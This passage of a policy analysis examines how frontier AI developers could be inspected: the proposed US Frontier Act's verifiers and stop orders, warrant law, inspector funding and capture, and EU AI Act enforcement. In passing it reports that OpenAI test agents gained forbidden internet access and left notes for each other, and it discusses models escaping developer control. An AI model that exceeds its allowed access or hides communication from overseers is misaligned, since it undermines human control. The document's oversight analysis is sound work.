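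The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were good enough. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives it access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time", but not an office at the company. A developer that obstructed the verifier could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The verifier could not give the developer orders. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

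The verifier would also have a good reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But the standard for adequate protection is loose. The bill counts protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, so a model with enormous expected benefits could meet the standard and still be quite dangerous.

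The thresholds also leave gaps. A company must pass both the spending and revenue thresholds, so one that spent $20 billion on a model but sold very little would not need a verifier. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The bill defines incidents more broadly than California's SB 53. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and "loss of control" of a model both count, even if nobody is hurt. The bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control". OpenAI might have had to report its agents' forbidden internet access in late May, or it might have argued that it had not lost control because it could still switch the agents off.

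Employees could report such events to the government confidentially but would have no new protection if their employer found out. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* criticises the sponsors for leaving out whistleblower rights that an earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had included. The omission looks worse since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. The Frontier Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind they want to override.

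Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He does not think it is clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough". Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

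Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks from advanced AI and set standards that companies must meet. Mills mentions no inspectors at companies and no power to halt a model. The main sanction is a penalty of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A company at the Frontier Act's top spending threshold spends about $9 million a day on AI, so it might accept one such fine to stay ahead, though several violations at once would cost more.

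Other senators were negotiating a separate draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of the introduced bills seems close to passing. The House sent the Frontier Act to two committees on 23 July, and it was still pending there in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As of 8 October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the Schatz–Warner bill. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, but they will normally need President Trump's signature to enact a bill. In September he dismissed AI executives' calls to slow down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios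 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### How an order to stop work would operate

The Frontier Act contains the most complete procedure for stopping a model. If a verifier finds that a model in internal use is likely to escape its developer's control and cause a disaster, the verifier refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

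The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent to wait. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. Issued back to back, the two orders could keep a model shut down for about four and a half months before the Secretary needed a new finding to renew. Each order must explain its basis and set conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must withdraw it once the developer meets them.

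A developer that objects to an order can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify it. The developer can then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal that court's decision. Disobeying an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

The Secretary's power depends on whether a risk is imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the state laws. The Secretary probably could not have used this power because of the message board at OpenAI, which in late May was hardly evidence of an impending disaster on that scale. Even the attack on Hugging Face may not have met the definition.

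Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of private verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". For example, the Secretary could require OpenAI to cut its test agents off from the internet without having to argue that the company was about to cause a catastrophe. The government would then order work to stop only as a last resort, after smaller orders had failed.

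Anthropic's draft sets a similarly high standard but would require the government to convince a court before blocking a model. Under the Frontier Act, the Secretary can act first and the company must challenge the order afterward. Going to court first offers more protection against a political decision, and it need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. Evidence is the harder problem, because even METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A judge who had to determine that a catastrophe was imminent would often face the same uncertainty, and the model would keep running in the meantime.

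American law already lets some inspectors stop work before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required federal officials to halt surface mining at once if they found an immediate danger to the public. Mine operators could seek temporary relief afterwards and get a decision within five days. The Frontier Act would be easier to defend if it also set a firm deadline for the first hearing. The 45-day limit on provisional orders would give little protection to a company whose rivals could catch up in two or three months.

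An order is also useless if the company cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain the ability to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. A regulator might reasonably ask a company to demonstrate that ability before an emergency. On-site evaluators could watch the demonstration, but a visiting team could do so just as well.

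Amodei's waiting period would apply without officials having to show that a model is dangerous. Once a company had trained a much more capable model, it could not use that model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. This would give people time to study the model before it was used to build its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to its own models and exempts safety work.

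The exemption for safety work would be the hardest part of such a rule to enforce. An experiment that makes a model better at following instructions may count as safety work and still make the next model more useful. A company might also improve its models in small steps, none large enough to trigger the rule. To check compliance, an outsider would need to see which jobs the new model was running and ask the researchers why. Embedded evaluators could do this more easily than officials who only receive reports, although someone working remotely could learn much of it from the computing logs.

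### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies to a company's offices as well as to homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let a federal workplace-safety inspector into the working areas without a warrant. A federal statute authorised such inspections, but the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant if the owner objected.

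The Court also made that warrant fairly easy to get. Officials can show a judge that they chose a business under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria, without showing that it has probably broken the law. A plan to inspect every AI company above a spending threshold would be hard to attack as arbitrary, since there are so few such companies.

Closely regulated industries, whose owners know that inspections come with the business, are an exception. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars, where police found stolen vehicles during a search without a warrant. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for similar searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by giving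 owners notice that inspections will happen and limiting when, where and what officials may inspect.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed lawmakers' options. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The Court noted that it had treated only four industries as closely regulated (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels, despite their long history of city and state regulation.

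Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today, because the state laws mostly require disclosure and no federal licence exists. But the Court observed in *Patel* that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and Congress could make a much better case that frontier AI does. An industry also doesn't need a long history of regulation to qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld inspections of mines without warrants, the Court rejected that requirement because it would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power.

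A statute could therefore try to create a closely regulated industry, with a licence, findings about specific dangers, and regular inspections within set limits. Because it would be risky to rely entirely on a court accepting that status, a safer law would also require officials to get a warrant when a company refused entry, and let a company challenge a demand for documents before any fine began to accrue. The law could require the company to preserve its logs during the challenge so that it couldn't destroy evidence. *Patel* similarly allows police who suspect that a hotel will tamper with its records to guard them until a decision.

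Under a warrant system, stationing inspectors at a company permanently is harder than sending them for a visit, because a warrant ordinarily covers a particular inspection and a judge might not approve one that lasted for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem because its inspectors work at companies that need its licence to operate and accept its rules as a condition of that licence. A law requiring resident inspectors at AI companies would probably also need to make the companies obtain a licence, or at least register, on condition that they accept the inspectors.

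Using private verifiers would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug tests by private railways because federal rules had strongly encouraged the tests. If a verifier could demand records "at any time", backed by daily fines, a judge might see it as much like the police in *Patel*. The sponsors' summary includes a hearing for companies that receive a stop order, and the sponsors would be wise to add one for companies that dispute a demand for records.

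The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is an existing model for admitting foreign inspectors. It covers international inspections of private American plants and provides for officials to seek a warrant when an owner refuses. Congress could use a similar procedure for Chinese inspectors at an AI company, though the plan's political obstacles would be greater than its constitutional ones.

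### Misuse and influence

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes pages about making AI behave well but nothing about the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office." An official with the power to stop a model could use that power to punish a company that had offended the president or to help a favoured rival. The punished company might lose its lead even if it won in court.

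The Frontier Act protects fairly well against this. The Secretary must give reasons and carry the burden of proof, orders expire, and Congress receives a copy of each one. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order. This clause would improve on the unexplained restrictions of June 2026, but it covers only those grounds, so an official who wanted to hold back a model over an ordinary cybersecurity worry might still try to do it informally.

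There is much less protection against an official who ignores a real danger. The Commerce Secretary serves the president, and Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". According to the sponsors' summary, Congress receives the Secretary's orders and twice-yearly reports on the use of the power, but nothing in the summary explicitly requires the Secretary to explain a refusal to act. The Secretary could hesitate, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did, without anyone outside the department knowing. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days and to send Congress a copy.

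Le Pogam also thinks that regulation suited to companies with large legal teams will let the largest developers write the rules and keep everyone else out. The claim about keeping others out is not very persuasive as a criticism of the Frontier Act, because the Act's heaviest duties start at $10 billion in spending, far more than a start-up like Argil would spend.

Better evidence supports the concern about who writes the rules. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but points out that the leaked draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and that it attempted nothing the essay describes. He thinks Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with a company that wants to race towards self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible.

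Amodei gives a different account in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, and that he called in June for the government to have the power to block releases, when few others did. Both men may be right about the facts. A company can support regulation in general and still soften the clause that would affect it most, and the court test in the draft would have made it much harder to block one of Anthropic's own models.

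### Whether slowing down is enough

Some critics think even a strong version of Amodei's plan would not prevent a disaster. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, said the plan would let companies get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. He thinks nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The wait of 60 to 90 days applies to each new model, so a company could keep automating its research and pause between models.

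Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Common Dreams reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states would build the technology first and that companies can build it safely.

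Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make a more basic objection. They argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. They say companies might carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The objection applies equally to embedded evaluators.

A ban would not remove the uncertainty. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, and someone would still have to decide which models do. When the answer is unclear, the Frontier Act lets a model keep running because the Secretary has to justify stopping it, whereas a pause would stop it along with all other advanced development. Amodei's waiting period is a compromise that stops one use of a model for a while, after which the agency has to justify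 any further restriction. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much people can learn about a model in three months, and METR needed 11 weeks to study one subject at one company.

Bullock has suggested testing Amodei's sincerity by writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support it publicly. Amodei has said he will make such a law one of his top priorities. He has also said he wants states to remain largely free to adopt stronger protections, but the bill Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some such protections.

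## Who would employ, pay and staff the inspectors

Inspectors sometimes have to report things a company would rather keep quiet, so it matters who pays them and who can dismiss them. The government could employ AI inspectors itself. Alternatively, developers could hire government-licensed private verifiers or jointly fund a standards body under federal oversight.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the inspectors | Who can remove them |
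|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | The agency | The agency's head and, indirectly, the president |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer they check | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer, by switching, or the government, by revoking the licence |
| Industry-funded standards body | Mostly the leading developers, jointly | The body | The body's management and board |

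### Government staff

One argument for using public officials is that there are few companies to inspect. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation relies on a new profession of private assessors to do much of the checking. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that with about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent. Officials also have access to classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. The government lacks the developers' methods and much of their talent, but Khan thinks it could acquire both.

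A developer can't fire a government inspector or withhold the inspector's salary, but it can complain to the inspector's superiors. Banks complained about some Federal Reserve examiners in 2026, and the Fed then reportedly sidelined those examiners. Politicians can interfere too. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned in July after about three months.

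A government can also weaken inspection by hiring too few inspectors. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An administration that disliked the rule could leave posts vacant. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens. If the agency had that power, a staff shortage would be more likely to delay a model than to let it through unchecked, so developers would have a reason to want the agency well staffed.

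### Private verifiers with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has developed the idea of private verification as "regulatory markets". *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments decide what results they want and license several private regulators that can show they achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one, but could choose which and could switch. To keep models from helping terrorists make biological weapons, for example, a panel of experts would license only regulators whose tests gave high confidence that a model was not vulnerable to such misuse. The panel would re-examine the regulators regularly, and any that fell short could lose their licences.

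Hadfield and Clark's case for private regulators rests mainly on expertise and investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for governing it. Private regulators could attract investors and engineers to build those tools, while Hadfield and Clark doubt that engineers in government would have the incentives or support to invent them. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare developers some duplicate inspections. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes licensed verifiers because the law then doesn't have to set detailed technical standards.

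Dean Ball's version, which he calls private governance, is voluntary. A developer that opts in and meets a heightened standard of care gets protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of its models. Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also describes companies opting in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity.

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have required every large frontier developer to retain a verifier, according to the sponsors' summary quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that CAISI's director would have licensed the verifiers. The Frontier Act, which replaced the draft in July, limits the requirement to the very largest developers.

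The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the main objection to these plans. A developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it, so a verifier with a reputation for strictness might lose customers. Hadfield and Clark answer that verifiers would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because one that failed to achieve the government's goals would lose its licence. That could work for self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents. But AI catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge verifiers this way, so a lenient verifier could have the same clean record as a strict one until a catastrophe happened.

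An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the objection. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

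The Frontier Act would leave the choice of verifier with the developer. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives has the same rules against financial ties and result-based fees as Illinois's law, but applies them only to the yearly compliance auditor. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for the more powerful verifiers to the Under Secretary. Its verification section also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a verifier it finds too strict.

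Other parts of the bill would make verifiers harder to influence. A verifier would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't demand changes before officials saw it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the bill would shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless verifier would risk its licence but would not have to pay for the damage.

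The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have good reason to inspect carefully. However, that incentive stops at the policy limit. An insurer that covers a developer for $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion.

States are already trying out the idea of private verification. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this year. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a developer in court but not protect it completely. Virginia is studying the model.

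Several supporters of private verification have ties to companies or groups with a stake in it. Jack Clark, Hadfield's co-author, co-founded Anthropic, and Ball now works at OpenAI. On her CV, Hadfield (2026) lists positions as a senior adviser to Fathom and a part-time visiting researcher at Google.

### How much an audit can establish

An auditor's approval means little unless outsiders know what the auditor could check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

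At AAL-1, auditors study a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Current practice reaches this level at best, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the whole organisation, including internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

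AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take even less on trust. At AAL-4, they would check continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so governments should not promise the public that much certainty, whoever employs the inspectors. Stationing inspectors at the company doesn't raise the level by itself, because inspectors who see only what the company selects must still trust that selection.

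To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. It also recommends a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

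Miles Brundage, the lead author and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs a nonprofit institute that promotes independent safety audits. Its backers include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

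### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers jointly fund a standards body under federal oversight. He modelled it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokerages. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he describes a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

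Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money so that the body can afford leading researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He also thinks it could start quickly, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Joint funding would have an advantage over private verification because developers could not switch examiners.

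The chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed the plan. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already oversees FINRA.

FINRA shows that an industry can pay for a large regulator. In 2024 it had $1.62 billion in operating revenue, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from member firms, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post. Its disciplinary record is less encouraging. The post cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 in which it had sanctioned investment bankers. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett,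 has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. After FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

An AI standards body might find it harder than FINRA does to stand up to the companies it oversees. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk upsetting one of them. If five or six developers paid for the AI body, each would supply a large part of its budget, and any of them could threaten to leave while the system was voluntary. A compulsory fee set by law would remove most of that leverage.

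Developers would also influence the tests. Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would design its first evaluations in consultation with them and build its own secret tests only later. He doesn't say who would appoint the board or who could dismiss the body's head. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understands the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory. He also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

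### Capture by money and by daily contact

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees. This can happen because the regulator depends on a company's fees or an official hopes for a job there. It can also happen without anyone gaining financially, because inspectors who see a company's staff every day can come to share their outlook.

Stationing inspectors at a company probably makes cultural capture worse. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, said that embedded auditors go to Friday staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks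 auditors mainly need access to people, because nobody can make sense of a million documents alone. Inspectors may therefore become less willing to criticise staff through the same conversations they need to understand the company.

Bank supervisors have had problems with regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His internal *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

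A later dispute at the New York Fed shows how hard it can be to tell whether an inspector lost a job for being too strict. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said the Fed dismissed her in 2012 because she would not change a critical finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and said it based such decisions on performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. Reporters published some of the recordings in 2014, but people who heard them still disagreed about whether her colleagues had been timid or careful.

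The revolving door between regulators and banks looks less worrying in studies than its reputation suggests. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. One might expect the opposite if examiners won jobs at banks by being lenient. The finding fits a simpler explanation, that banks hire former regulators because they understand complicated rules. However, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

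AI inspectors may be more tempted than either group. They would have only a few potential employers at the frontier, and a job offer might include shares worth far more than a government salary. Employees who own such shares also gain if a regulator is lenient, so before starting work, inspectors would need to sell any they own.

### What the remedies can do

Wills lists several remedies that other industries use. Agencies can move supervisors between companies at least every five years and have them do more of their work off site. They can also examine the same question at several companies at once, which makes an unusually lenient judgement easier to notice. Finally, they can require departing staff to wait before joining a company they supervised.

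Rotating inspectors between companies addresses daily contact most directly, but it discards their knowledge of a company's systems and people just as they have acquired it. There is little direct evidence on how often to rotate them. A five-year limit would be very long in AI, where a developer could go through several generations of models in that time. Moving inspectors every two years might be more sensible, and a government team that covered all the developers could do this without losing experienced staff. The team would have to make sure that inspectors didn't carry one company's secrets to the next.

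US law already makes senior examiners of a bank wait a year before working for it. A longer wait would weaken the temptation to favor a future employer, but it might also keep good candidates from applying, especially in a field where skills go out of date after a year away. A ban on hiring inspectors from industry could exclude even more good candidates, because developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. An agency could instead hire these people but not assign them to inspect their former employer for the first year or two.

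Having companies pay fees to the state stops inspectors from depending directly on a client, but only if companies can't choose their regulator. Before the 2008 crisis, some American lenders could change federal supervisors by changing their type of charter, and the supervisors depended on the lenders' fees. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation later found that another lender, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of that agency's revenue. The agency was slow to act against Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history, and Congress later abolished the agency. Hadfield and Clark would deliberately let developers switch regulators, so their plan depends heavily on officials catching lenient regulators.

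Better evidence supports having a second team check the first. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule, which lets researchers compare their judgements of the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. The study linked this leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, differences in resources, and found no support for the revolving door as a cause.

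The second team has to look at the original evidence, though. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, visiting inspectors did not examine the leak because they chose their cases from short summaries. For AI, a small team from another office could pick a few of the resident inspectors' conclusions each quarter and repeat the work from the company's raw records.

### How many inspectors, and at what pay

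Bank supervision gives a rough idea of how many inspectors AI would need. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in total. The United States has three to six frontier AI companies, depending on how one defines the frontier. Teams of the same size would require between 45 inspectors (three companies with 15 each) and 120 (six companies with 20 each).

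The estimate could be too high, because the largest banks have far more employees than any specialist AI developer. It could also be too low, because AI changes faster than banking and inspectors have no settled way to measure its risks. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Fifteen people could plausibly cover training, security, biology and the other main specialties, which would be much harder for a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic. A second team a quarter as large as the first would raise the upper figure to 150.

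Few AI regulators have that many suitable people. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but they test models and do research, and have no power to supervise companies. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but much of its work has nothing to do with frontier models. An American inspectorate at the top of the range would need about as many people as either organisation built up over several years, and would have to compete with developers and private verifiers to hire them.

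Pay would make it hard to recruit inspectors. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Bank regulators and the SEC already have separate, higher pay scales, and Congress could let an AI agency do the same. The agency probably wouldn't have to match the companies' pay, since some people would accept less to serve the public or to see the work of every leading developer at once. But it would have to pay enough that candidates didn't consider the job a serious financial mistake.

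The total cost would still be small compared with what the developers spend. If each inspector cost $1 million a year, including salary, benefits, equipment and support, a staff of 120 would cost $120 million, about an eighth of what FINRA collected from its members in regulatory fees in 2024. Six developers splitting that equally would each pay $20 million, which a company at the Frontier Act's top spending threshold spends on AI in a little over two days. A compulsory fee could therefore easily pay for the inspectors without letting any company choose its own inspectors.

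## The European Union's enforcement powers, step by step

Officials in the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels can already make a frontier developer answer questions and hand over a model for testing. Since 2 August 2026, they have also been able to fine developers that don't comply. Their powers come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The Act gives some powers to the AI Office and others to the Commission, but it defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so in law they are the same authority.

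### Which models the rules cover

In *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

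A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice will often be due before training ends. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is about as capable as those above it, which could include a small but strong model like o1-mini.

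Under Article 53, every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

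The definition of a serious incident is fairly narrow. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The break-in at Hugging Face might count as serious harm to property, but the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May would not have met the definition.

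Developers have had these duties since August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish violations. Models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This exception matters less over time because frontier developers often replace their best models.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how thorough a risk assessment has to be. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this another way.

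The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, a developer writes a safety framework, gives the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and test results, and usually has outside evaluators test the model. The chapter also sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". For example, a developer has two days to report its model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

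Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but the AI Office has no agreed checklist for it and must judge whatever methods Meta offers instead.

The Code shares a weakness with the American state laws, in that each developer decides how much risk it will accept and explains why. But the AI Office can question the explanation, which California's officials have no clear power to do. Signing the Code also has a small financial benefit, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

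### From a suspicion to a request for information

The Act lists the Commission's powers roughly in order of severity.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | Check compliance with the Act and the Code, and receive complaints | A complaint must come from a company building on the model and give reasons |
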